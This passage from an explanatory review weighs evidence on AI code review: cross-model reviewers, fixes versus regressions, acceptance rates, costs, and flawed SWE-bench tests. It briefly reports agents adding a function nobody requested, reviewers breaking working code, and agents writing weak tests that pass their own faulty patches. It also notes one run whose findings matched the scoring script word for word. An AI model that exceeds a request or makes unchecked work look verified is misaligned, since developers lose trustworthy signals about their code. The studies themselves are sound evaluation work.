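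Evidence from outside programming is less encouraging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have disclosed no direct link. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. A panel of reviewers could likewise outvote the one that spotted the fault.

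### Ten ways to review the same work

These studies count the mistakes of models that write code or answer questions, whereas Song compared reviewers directly. According to his logs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then planted five faults in each, 150 in all, ranging from factual errors to missing functionality. Song had each item reviewed three times in each of ten ways, for a total of 900 sessions. The prompts asked for errors but didn't tell the reviewer to assume there were any, so the results concern model review in general rather than adversarial review specifically.

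The averages below cover all three kinds of item, in per cent. "Request" means the instructions from which Claude had produced the item.

| Reviewer | Session | Request visible | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Fresh | Yes | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Fresh | No | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fresh | No | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fresh | No | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
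| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing session | Yes | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fresh | No | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fresh | Yes | 30.6 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fresh | Yes | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fresh, as a sub-agent | Yes | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing session, second pass | Yes | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

Claude's F1 was 28.6% in a fresh session with the request hidden and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, a difference that was not significant. In a fresh session with the request visible, its F1 was 23.8%. These figures don't suggest that clearing the conversation helps by itself, although doing so is widely advised. Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation did worst, and this was the only set-up that differed significantly from the fresh session with the request hidden.

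GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead over Claude's fresh session could be due to chance. With the request visible, that lead came entirely from the tutorials, where GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude 24.5%. On the ten code items, Claude scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the faults in the code but raised more false alarms. Ten items are too few to show that Claude is the better reviewer of its own code, but the results don't support replacing it with GPT-5.4.

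An outside model also raises false alarms of its own. Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that some feature or tool didn't exist. Song sorted the false alarms by keyword and did not check the results by hand.

### Two reviews together

The result that most favours using a second model comes from combining reviews. In the first run, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 faults and GPT-5.4 found 64, both without the request. They shared 35, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh Claude reviews together found significantly fewer, 64 (42.7%). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the two-model total only to 58.0%.

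However, GPT-5.4 alone found more faults than Claude alone, so replacing one of the Claude reviews with a GPT-5.4 review could raise the total just because GPT-5.4 is a stronger reviewer. To check this, Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 items where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 faults and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

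An experiment could separate a reviewer's ability from the effect of using a different model only if each model wrote some of the code and reviewed all of it. If Claude did better on GPT-5.4's code and GPT-5.4 did better on Claude's, a team would have good reason to pair them. If GPT-5.4 did better on both, the team should use the stronger reviewer. Song had only one writer, so his data fit either explanation. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang et al., 2026) paired Claude and Codex in both directions but scored the revised programs rather than the review findings.

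A deeper problem with this test for blind spots is that Claude planted the faults on purpose, while a blind spot is a mistake the writer doesn't notice making. In Mahmud's Verilog experiment, reviewers missed real faults three times as often as planted ones.

The records contain no raw output from any of the 360 Claude review sessions. Song excluded one run because 92% of its finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. He calls the rest unverified. He is the paper's only author, and nobody independently checked the list of faults.

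The experiment's setup and scoring could have favoured either side. The program that matched findings to faults gave credit for naming the right line, even if the finding described the wrong problem. It also looked for Korean keywords, and 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder it used. He also reanalysed published results from another benchmark, where mixing models raised recall by a negligible 0.5 percentage points.

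### Hiding the requirements

Without the request, F1 rose from 24.0% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 26.8% to 29.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but barely changed for GPT-5.4. Song suggests that a reviewer with no requirements to check the work against has to judge it on its merits. He did not test whether the gains were significant, and Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions are counted as reviews that found nothing.

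On code, by contrast, the strongest outside reviewer, GPT-5.4, did worse without the request, with its F1 falling from 37.2% to 29.8%. This result also rests on ten items, but they are the closest to checking code against a specification.

Even if hiding the requirements did help weaker models, it would only help them find crashes or contradictions within the code. A reviewer needs the specification to find mismatches with it. A team that wants to catch both kinds of problem could add a second pass without the specification.

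### A test on the writer's real mistakes

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, used faults that arose when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to HumanEval and MBPP tasks, rather than planted faults. Dong kept all 110 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, along with 150 that passed both. Three of the five reviewers, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku itself, read every program eight times, and the other two read each one four times. Dong counted a program as rejected if, in any reading, a reviewer reported a fault serious enough to block it.

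GPT-5.6 Terra rejected 30.0% of the faulty programs Haiku wrote and 16.0% of the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the same company as Haiku, rejected only 3.6% of the faulty programs and 3.3% of the correct ones. When Haiku reviewed its own code, its rejection rate for faulty programs was 12.7 percentage points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's.

This apparent advantage for the outside model disappears when minor findings are also counted. Sonnet then flagged 59.1% of the faulty programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 34.5% and 19.3%. Their d' values are about 0.6 and 0.5, so Sonnet was no worse at telling faulty code from correct code, but it had rated most of its objections as too minor to block anything.

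The eight readings also favoured GPT-5.6 Terra. The Claude models ran at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so repeated readings added little. GPT-5.6 Terra's lead over Sonnet in faulty programs rejected was 10.1 points after one reading and 26.4 after eight.

GPT-5.6 Terra, Haiku and GPT-6 Astra all failed to reject the same 57 faulty programs. Astra, another OpenAI model, read each program four times. Two model raters judged that in 44 of these cases the specification didn't settle what the hidden tests expected. One of the raters was the Claude agent that had run the study for Dong, so the figure needs an independent check. If it is roughly right, a clearer specification would help more in these cases than adding another reviewer.

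### An approval based on part of the code

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, tried having models from different companies review each other's work in a commercial tool that Xu develops. Either Codex or Claude answered a question about an existing codebase, such as where a bug was or which tests were missing, and the other reviewed the answer. The reviewers did not check new code against a specification.

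In the pilot, 8 of 20 reviews (40%) contained at least one material finding, meaning one that would substantially improve the answer's correctness, safety or something equally important. With so few reviews, the 95% interval runs from 19.1% to 63.9%. Claude Opus 5 decided which findings were material, checking factual claims against the source code, and no person checked its decisions. Codex made material findings in 6 of its 10 reviews of Claude's answers, and Claude in 2 of its 10 reviews of Codex's, but the tasks differed too much to rank the two. No model reviewed its own answers, so the pilot can't show whether using another company's model made any difference.

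While building the system, Xu and Chen found a fault that matters more to other teams than the pilot's figures do. The system waited for a usable reply from the reviewer but didn't check that the reviewer had received all of the material. A reviewer that had received only the beginning could reply that it saw no problems, and the system would count the review as complete.

Xu and Chen reproduced the fault with simulated reviewers and an input of 300,000 characters. They cut off delivery after 1%, 50% and 99% of the text, and one character before the end. The old version counted the review as complete every time, for both the Claude and the Codex set-up, while the repaired version always recorded a failed delivery. They don't report whether any of the 20 pilot reviews had run on incomplete material.

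If the shop's discount function came at the end of a large diff, a reviewer that received the specification and only the first half of the changes could correctly report no faults in what it had read. The shop would then take this as approval of the discount rule from a second company's model. Changing the prompt or the reviewer wouldn't prevent that.

Xu and Chen found two similar faults later. The system could count a review as complete even though someone had cancelled it at the last moment, and it accepted a well-formed verdict from a reviewer whose process had ended with an error. They discovered the second fault after collecting 25 observations for their next study. They hadn't recorded how each process ended and couldn't tell which observations were affected, so they set all 25 aside and started again. For every review, the system now logs whether the whole input arrived and how the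 process ended.

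## Is the code better after the review?

Song's mixed pair of reviewers found more planted faults than two Claude reviews did, but finding more faults doesn't guarantee better code, because the writer can respond to a correct finding with a wrong repair. Suppose a reviewer correctly reports that the online shop's function withholds the discount from an order of exactly 100. The writer changes the test from `total > 100` to `total > 99`. That order now gets its discount, but so does an order of 99.50, which shouldn't.

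A false alarm can do more damage. Suppose the reviewer wrongly claims that the function discounts gift cards, and the writer subtracts their value from a total that already excludes them before taking the 10%. A customer with 150 of ordinary goods and 50 of gift cards should pay 185, as the original function charged, but now pays 190.

To measure the effect of a review, an experimenter can run the same tests on the code before and after it. A *fix* is a program that failed before the review and passes afterwards. A *regression* is a program that passed before and fails afterwards. The net gain is the difference between them:

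net gain = fixes − regressions

The better the writer is, the fewer faults there are to fix and the more working programs the reviewer can break.

### One review of 116 contest programs

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* reports fixes and regressions for two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each wrote Python solutions to 116 medium and hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. Hidden tests scored the programs.

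The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, had one turn and couldn't run code. It was instructed to identify bugs, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, then return either the original draft or an improved version as a complete program. It was not told to assume the draft was wrong, so the results are about model review in general, not adversarial review in particular. The reviewer also made the changes itself, so the writer could not reject a false alarm.

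| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before (%) | Solved after (%) | Fixes | Regressions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6 | 89.7 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 84.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4 | 82.8 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

Both gains on GPT-5.5's drafts are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The loss when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts is also significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.046).

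Review could improve the code less when fewer drafts were faulty. GPT-5.5 wrote 33 faulty programs and Claude wrote 10. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it repaired 79% of the faulty ones and broke 6% of the working ones. At those rates, a reviewer would break as many programs as it repaired if about 7% of the drafts were faulty. Claude's own drafts were just above that level, at 8.6%, so even a reviewer this good would have improved them little.

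GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Claude's working programs when it reviewed them. In one case, it replaced a correct method for finding the median of a moving window with one that used a different data structure, and the program failed. When it reviewed its own code, it deleted a check that handled an edge case. Claude broke one of its own programs by changing how the program counted optional digits.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to start over when it is unsure, while Claude tends to repair one detail and keep the rest. But they didn't count rewrites, and the repair they cite as typical of Claude is listed as GPT-5.5's in their table of cases. They propose asking the reviewer, before it writes any code, to decide whether to intervene, but they haven't tested this.

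### Was it reviewing or solving the task again?

A reviewer that must return a whole program could solve the problem from scratch instead of correcting the draft. Claude solved 106 of the 116 tasks alone and 104 when it reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts. Claude alone cost $0.226 per task, while GPT-5.5's draft and Claude's review together cost $0.443. A team with access to both models would therefore have solved two more tasks, at about half the cost, by having Claude write the code alone.

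The final scores also depended more on the reviewer than on the writer. With Claude as the reviewer, the models solved 89.7% of tasks from GPT-5.5's drafts and 91.4% from Claude's. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, they solved 84.5% and 82.8%, respectively. We would expect this if each reviewer redid much of the work. But GPT-5.5 solved only 71.6% alone, so the drafts, a second attempt, or both must have helped it.

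Separating these explanations would have required giving GPT-5.5 a second attempt at each problem without showing it a draft. For Claude, a task-by-task comparison of its solo programs with its reviews of GPT-5.5's drafts would help. If Claude solved problems as a reviewer that it had failed alone, the drafts may have been useful. The paper's table of paired comparisons does not include this one.

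At least one of the 26 fixes changed only formatting, not the program's logic. GPT-5.5 had wrapped a solution in formatting marks that stopped the evaluator from reading it as Python, and Claude removed them, which a script could also have done. The paper describes this one case and gives no total for fixes of this kind. If 12 or more of the 26 were like it, the remaining 14 or fewer would not differ significantly from the 5 regressions, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. Formatting errors might also explain part of GPT-5.5's gain from reviewing itself.

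### Keeping repairs from breaking working code

Agents also cause regressions outside of review. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark in which agents maintain a codebase over many rounds, measures how often an agent finishes without breaking a test that used to pass. Most models did this in fewer than a quarter of the samples, and only two models, both Claude Opus, did it in more than half. Each further round of review and repair gives the writer another chance to break something.

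One remedy is to require every finding to cite the specification. In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) used language models to help rewrite 44 popular Python libraries as single files that need no outside packages. Each rewrite had to match the original library's behavior, which was the standard for its tests. They report that linking review to a written contract cut the volume of review to a fifth and eliminated compatibility regressions.

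A reviewer without such a contract might "correct" an odd behaviour that users of the original library depend on. The contract gives the writer a reason to refuse the change. This is an account of one project's development, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Still, it supports the rule that would have helped in the Astropy case, where the agents added a function nobody had requested.

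### Forty runs with no change in the result

In most workflows, the model that wrote the code decides what to do with the review's findings. *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) tested such a workflow on 12 real GitHub issues from five projects. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took turns as writer and reviewer, and each was to write twice per issue, for 48 planned runs. The writer produced a patch, the other model reviewed it, and the writer judged the findings and could revise its code. The same hidden tests scored the patch before the review and after any revision.

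In the 40 runs that finished, four patches passed both before and after the review, and the other 36 failed both times. The review therefore produced no fixes and no regressions.

That doesn't show that the review was useless. If the 36 failing runs were independent, zero fixes would be consistent with a true repair rate of up to about 8%, at 95% confidence. But they came from at most 12 issues, and counting each issue once raises the limit to about 22%. The absence of regressions is even less informative, because there were only four working patches to break, from two issues.

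The set-up also gave the reviewer little to work with. For nine of the 12 issues, the models received only the title, because someone had edited the description after the fix and it might have given away the answer. None of the 30 finished runs on these issues passed. The reviewer saw a shortened version of the changes, had no tools and could write at most 800 tokens.

Pass or fail is also a coarse measure. If a patch has three faults and the review leads the writer to fix two, the patch still fails the tests. Shakhabov warns against concluding that the reviewer found nothing, because the study didn't check whether the reviewer's findings were correct.

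Eight runs stopped early, six of them with GPT-6.1-Sol as the writer. In five of the eight, the first test had already run but the system failed to save its result, so nobody can tell whether those runs began with working code. Shakhabov had also used the same issues in earlier pilots, so they weren't a fresh test of the workflow.

### What developers report from their own projects

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained for its Codex agent. When the reviewer comments on a pull request at OpenAI, the author changes the code in response 52.7% of the time. It comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

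OpenAI deliberately accepted lower recall to reduce false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want to show a finding only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a real fault saves an hour, checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. Each finding then saves 20 minutes on average if 60% of findings are correct, but loses 10 minutes if only 20% are. With these invented figures, reporting findings saves time overall only when more than a third of them are correct. An adversarial prompt that adds mostly doubtful findings can therefore leave a team worse off, even if it catches a few more faults.

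The OpenAI reviewer can search the repository and run code, which helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms in the company's tests. Kumar's advice to supply only the diff therefore shouldn't apply to reviewers with such tools.

OpenAI also reports that fewer merged pull requests now need follow-up bug fixes. This measures code quality more directly than any acceptance rate, but the post gives no figure and no comparison with similar unreviewed work.

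Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a more thorough system, in which several agents search a pull request for bugs and check one another's findings before posting them. On changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84% of reviews produce findings, with an average of 7.5. Engineers at Anthropic marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, though some unmarked findings may also be wrong. The share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but more comments don't necessarily mean better code.

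Three reports concern adversarial review specifically. In *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent*, Yoshimi, Terasaki and Yamada (2026) had Claude Code build a website, then had Codex review it adversarially in a fresh session. Codex had to describe each problem, explain concretely how it could cause a failure, and propose a correction. One fault it found could have let a private record change the web address of a public one, because the private and public datasets shared objects in memory. The project logged 25 issues.

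After the corrections, another adversarial review found more problems. Yoshimi and colleagues don't report how many of these were regressions and how many the first review had missed. They also checked claimed repairs on the running website and found dates that had looked right in the code but became outdated after publication.

At the software company Comfy, four models each do an adversarial review and a separate search for edge cases. According to Comfy's *How we got four rival AI labs to fight over our code*, these reviewers report too much on purpose. Claude Opus then reads the changed files, discards most of the findings and passes on at most ten. This spares the writer many false alarms, but Opus can also discard a real fault.

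A review step may also become less useful as the coding model improves. A developer at Insight Tech APAC (2026) had added an adversarial self-review because the company's coding agent often delivered half a feature or missed a security boundary. The review caught such faults before the pull request opened and saved 5 to 15 rounds of comments. Now that Claude Opus 5 writes the code, the developer no longer considers the review worthwhile. This is one person's judgement, but it fits the contest results, in which Claude's stronger drafts left little for a reviewer to improve.

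### How often findings lead to changes

Independent studies find very different acceptance rates, largely because they count different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by review agents in 341 Python projects and counted the discussions that someone had marked as resolved on GitHub. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes to the code itself in 300 projects. It counted suggested code as adopted only if the merged version was closer to the suggestion than to the original.

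| Source | What it counts | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot comments marked as resolved | 72.9 |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Cursor comments marked as resolved | 67.2 |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Codex comments marked as resolved | 54.8 |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments that the author addressed with a code change | 52.7 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Discussions begun by an agent and followed by a related change in the merged code | 31.2 |
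| Zhong and colleagues | Agents' code suggestions adopted in the merged code | 16.6 |

The lowest figure leaves 83.4% of suggestions unadopted, but not all of those were wrong. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 unadopted suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect, while in 24.0% of cases the developer fixed the problem in another way. In a further 11.2%, someone claimed to have fixed the problem, but the researchers found no matching change.

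Resolution marks can also understate acceptance. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that were still open and found that developers had accepted the agent's comment in 114 of them. In 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, and in 67 the suggestion was incorrect. Most open comments provide no such evidence, because only 1,056 of 15,652 had any reply.

Almost all of this field evidence concerns human-written code. Of the 155,397 discussions that agents began in the projects Zhong and colleagues studied, only 928 were about code written by an agent, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work. OpenAI's 46% is the only acceptance rate here specifically for agent-written code.

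### An accepted finding may still be wrong

Developers accept findings for reasons other than correctness. A suggested change may look harmless, or the author may want to close the discussion and merge the code. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, the best predictor of a comment's resolution was whether it included code that the developer could apply directly. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, with older tools, short comments and comments with code snippets were more likely to lead to changes.

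Suppose a reviewer recommends that the shop's function reject negative amounts, and the writer adds the check. If the shop records refunds as negative amounts, refunds stop working, but the finding would still count as a success in every acceptance rate. Such errors would be harder to notice with a coding agent that applies suggestions automatically, because its agreement doesn't mean a person has checked them.

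Even a real fault may survive the change meant to fix it. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity that isn't positive. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The developer adds a check that rejects negative numbers, but the function still accepts zero. A later version rejects zero too, but then someone edits a helper function and the fault returns. The original comment stays marked as resolved throughout.

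To test how often such shortcuts fail, Alenezi built artificial revision histories for small Python programs, with 441 review comments about known faults. One rule counted a comment as resolved once the lines it referred to had changed. This was wrong in 73% of the checks where the fault was still there. Another rule stopped checking after the first apparent success, so it missed every fault that came back.

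Checks written from the review comments and rerun whenever relevant code changed caught 88.3% of returning faults. They still marked 13% of remaining faults as resolved, because a comment may describe only part of the problem. The histories were artificial, so these percentages don't estimate how often developers on GitHub close a discussion too early.

### What a review costs

In the contest experiment, having Claude review GPT-5.5's draft added $0.25 per task, or about $1.40 per net task gained. GPT-5.5's review of its own draft added $0.12 per task, or about $0.95 per net task gained. Claude's review of its own draft raised the cost by 72% and produced no gain.

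Reviews of real pull requests vary much more in price. daily.dev puts Anthropic's system at $15 to $25 per pull request, and Anthropic says a review takes 20 minutes on average. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, paid a median of $0.98 per review in its first month, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). The median review took under four minutes. Cloudflare ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 pull requests, an average of about 2.7 each, so a pull request cost more on average than a single review.

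Developers used an override to force approval on only 0.6% of those pull requests, but that rate doesn't measure how many unnecessary changes they made to satisfy the reviewer. The system produced 159,103 findings in the month. At five minutes each, checking them would take developers about 13,000 hours and would probably cost far more than the reviews themselves.

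## How does review compare with automated tests?

A developer has to read and judge every finding a reviewer reports, but a computer can rerun a test suite after each change without anybody's attention. An automated test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Here are four tests for the online shop's discount function, for orders without gift cards:

| Order | Specification requires | Function returns | Result |
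|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | Pass |
| 200 | 180 | 180 | Pass |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | Fail |
| 101 | 90.90 | 91 | Fail |

A suite with only the first two orders would pass and miss all three faults. Even all four tests don't catch the missing log, because they check only the amount due. A test would have to read the log to catch that fault.

### What a test result can establish

A failing test shows a mismatch only if the test is right. As *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains, a test needs an input and a judgement of the correct output, and a model that writes tests can misjudge the output. Suppose the person or model writing the shop's tests reads "100 or more" as "more than 100" and expects an order of 100 to cost 100. The faulty function then passes and a corrected one fails. Ambiguity causes a similar problem, because a test for the order that mixes goods and gift cards has to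 expect one price although the specification allows two.

Tests made from existing code have a different weakness. An agent might run the faulty function on an order of 100 and save its answer, 100, as the expected result. The function will then always pass that test. *Nexus* (2025), which presents a system for generating expected results, points out that such tests can detect later changes in behaviour but can't show that the code meets its specification.

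A passing test suite also checks only the cases it runs. A reviewer can go through the specification clause by clause, look for the line that logs the discount, and reason about all orders of 100 or more at once. But the reviewer may be wrong about any clause, as the false alarms on short functions showed, while a failed test at least gives the developer an input to rerun.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

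Much of the evidence on misleading test results comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks used in several of the experiments described earlier. Its hidden tests come from the pull requests that fixed the issues. Developers wrote these tests to check one particular change, so the tests may miss some faulty alternatives.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches that three tools had produced and that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark ran only the test files that the original pull request had changed. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had GPT-4o mini write tests to expose differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and found differences for 29.6% of the patches.

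A patch can behave differently and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of the patches that differed and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. From this, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

One wrong patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When automatic evaluation was off, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary. The patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted ordinary points but also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it should reject. Wang and colleagues had to read two other functions to tell from the code that the patch was wrong, while a test with an imaginary coordinate showed the problem immediately.

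Later agents had the same problem. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified and used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages:

1. GPT-5 wrote new tests, including some for lines related to the fix that the tests had not yet run.
2. It wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, then added tests to reject them.

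The method is described as adversarial, but it targets the test suite and uses no adversarial review prompt. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Earlier extra tests from *UTBoost* (2025) rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. *UTBoost* had found 169 wrongly passed patches in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset, partly by correcting the script that reads test results. The gap between 105 and 2,184 rejections shows how much a passing result depends on the strength of the tests.

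The comparison also depends on what counts as a requirement. In one Django issue, developers wanted to change how the framework passes a database password to another program. The original test used a text password, and 25 patches passed it but failed with a numeric one, because the password had to be text by the time it reached the program. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. Shen and colleagues had a similar doubt about many of the Django patches in their study.

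Still, most of the faults in a sample of 100 rejected patches were more basic than that. Two authors classified the patches and found wrong logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35.

Code that passes its tests can also be unfit to merge for other reasons. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. After using that rate to adjust for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimates that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests.

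Some of those patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the specification may not mention, so half is not an estimate of how often passing code doesn't match its specification. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Tests that reject correct code

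Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests demanded a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour the description didn't ask for. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

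A problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows the first kind of flaw. The issue was a request for diagrams to include type information already present in the code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. An agent could produce the right diagrams and still fail the tests because it had given the function another name.

Automated tests can reject code that does what its description asks, as happened with a SymPy problem in one benchmark. The original pull request fixed three faults in one function, but the benchmark's description covered only one of them. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

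OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. METR found a much lower rate in its own small check. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid patches.

In the February report, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By July 2026 it had audited that benchmark too and withdrawn the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Agents that could run tests and inspect the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task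 found 249 (34.1%). Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they could have missed other broken ones.

The audit found that some tests enforced details absent from the prompt, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The largest disagreement between the engineers and the agent-assisted review was over weak coverage, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review.

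Strengthening a weak test suite can make it too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 issues (10.6%) enforced details of the developers' own fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Excluding the 53 issues still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

If a study scores reviewers against flawed tests, it can count correct judgments as errors. A reviewer that accepts a correct Pylint patch would be recorded as missing a fault if the patch fails only because its function name differs from the one used in the tests. A reviewer that rejects a SymPy patch that wrongly allows imaginary points would be recorded as raising a false alarm if the patch passes the tests.

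### Tests written by coding agents

The agent that writes the code often writes its tests too, and many of these tests check little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) reports that in agent-written pull requests, the share of new test files with strong checks on results ranged from 18% to 67%, depending on the agent. Strong checks appeared in 18.2% of pull requests that added features and 25.6% of those that fixed bugs. A test that only confirms that the shop's function runs without crashing would pass despite all three faults.

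An agent can also repeat its own misunderstanding in the test it writes. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django issue about a filter that should accept only the values true and false. The agent added a check for this and a test. But Python treats 1 as equal to true, so the filter still accepted 1, and the patch failed the hidden test. The patch looked convincing because it changed the right code and came with a relevant test.

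Model-written tests can reject good code too. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) examined 54 programs that passed an expanded benchmark suite but failed the tests their models had written alongside them. The researchers ran the same tests on the benchmark's reference solutions, which failed in 53 of the 54 cases.

That makes the tests the likely cause of most rejections. It doesn't prove that every test was wrong, since a test may call a helper function that exists only in the original program or make a different assumption about which inputs are allowed.

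### Running the reviewer's proposed fix

A team can also use tests to check a reviewer's claims. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen built a filter for their fullest prompt, the one that asks for a fix. The filter runs the original program and the proposed fix on the same tests. Some come from the benchmark, and GPT-4o writes others from the task description. There are four main outcomes:

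1. **Both programs pass and give the same outputs.** The fix was unnecessary, so the filter overturns the rejection.
2. **Both fail.** The extra tests may be wrong, so the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests. The reviewer can judge again up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that doesn't settle the matter, the rejection stands.
3. **The original passes and the fix fails.** The reviewer would have broken working code, so the filter overturns the rejection.
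4. **The original fails and the fix passes.** The rejection stands.

Averaged over five models, the filter cut false alarms from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. On QuixBugs they fell from 51.0% to 24.0%. The table gives the rates before and after filtering on the two larger benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | HumanEval: correct code rejected | HumanEval: faulty code accepted | MBPP: correct code rejected | MBPP: faulty code accepted |
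|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7, then 23.2 | 0.0, then 1.8 | 88.7, then 40.0 | 0.0, then 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0, then 5.8 | 7.8, then 6.4 | 30.1, then 10.2 | 11.1, then 10.2 |
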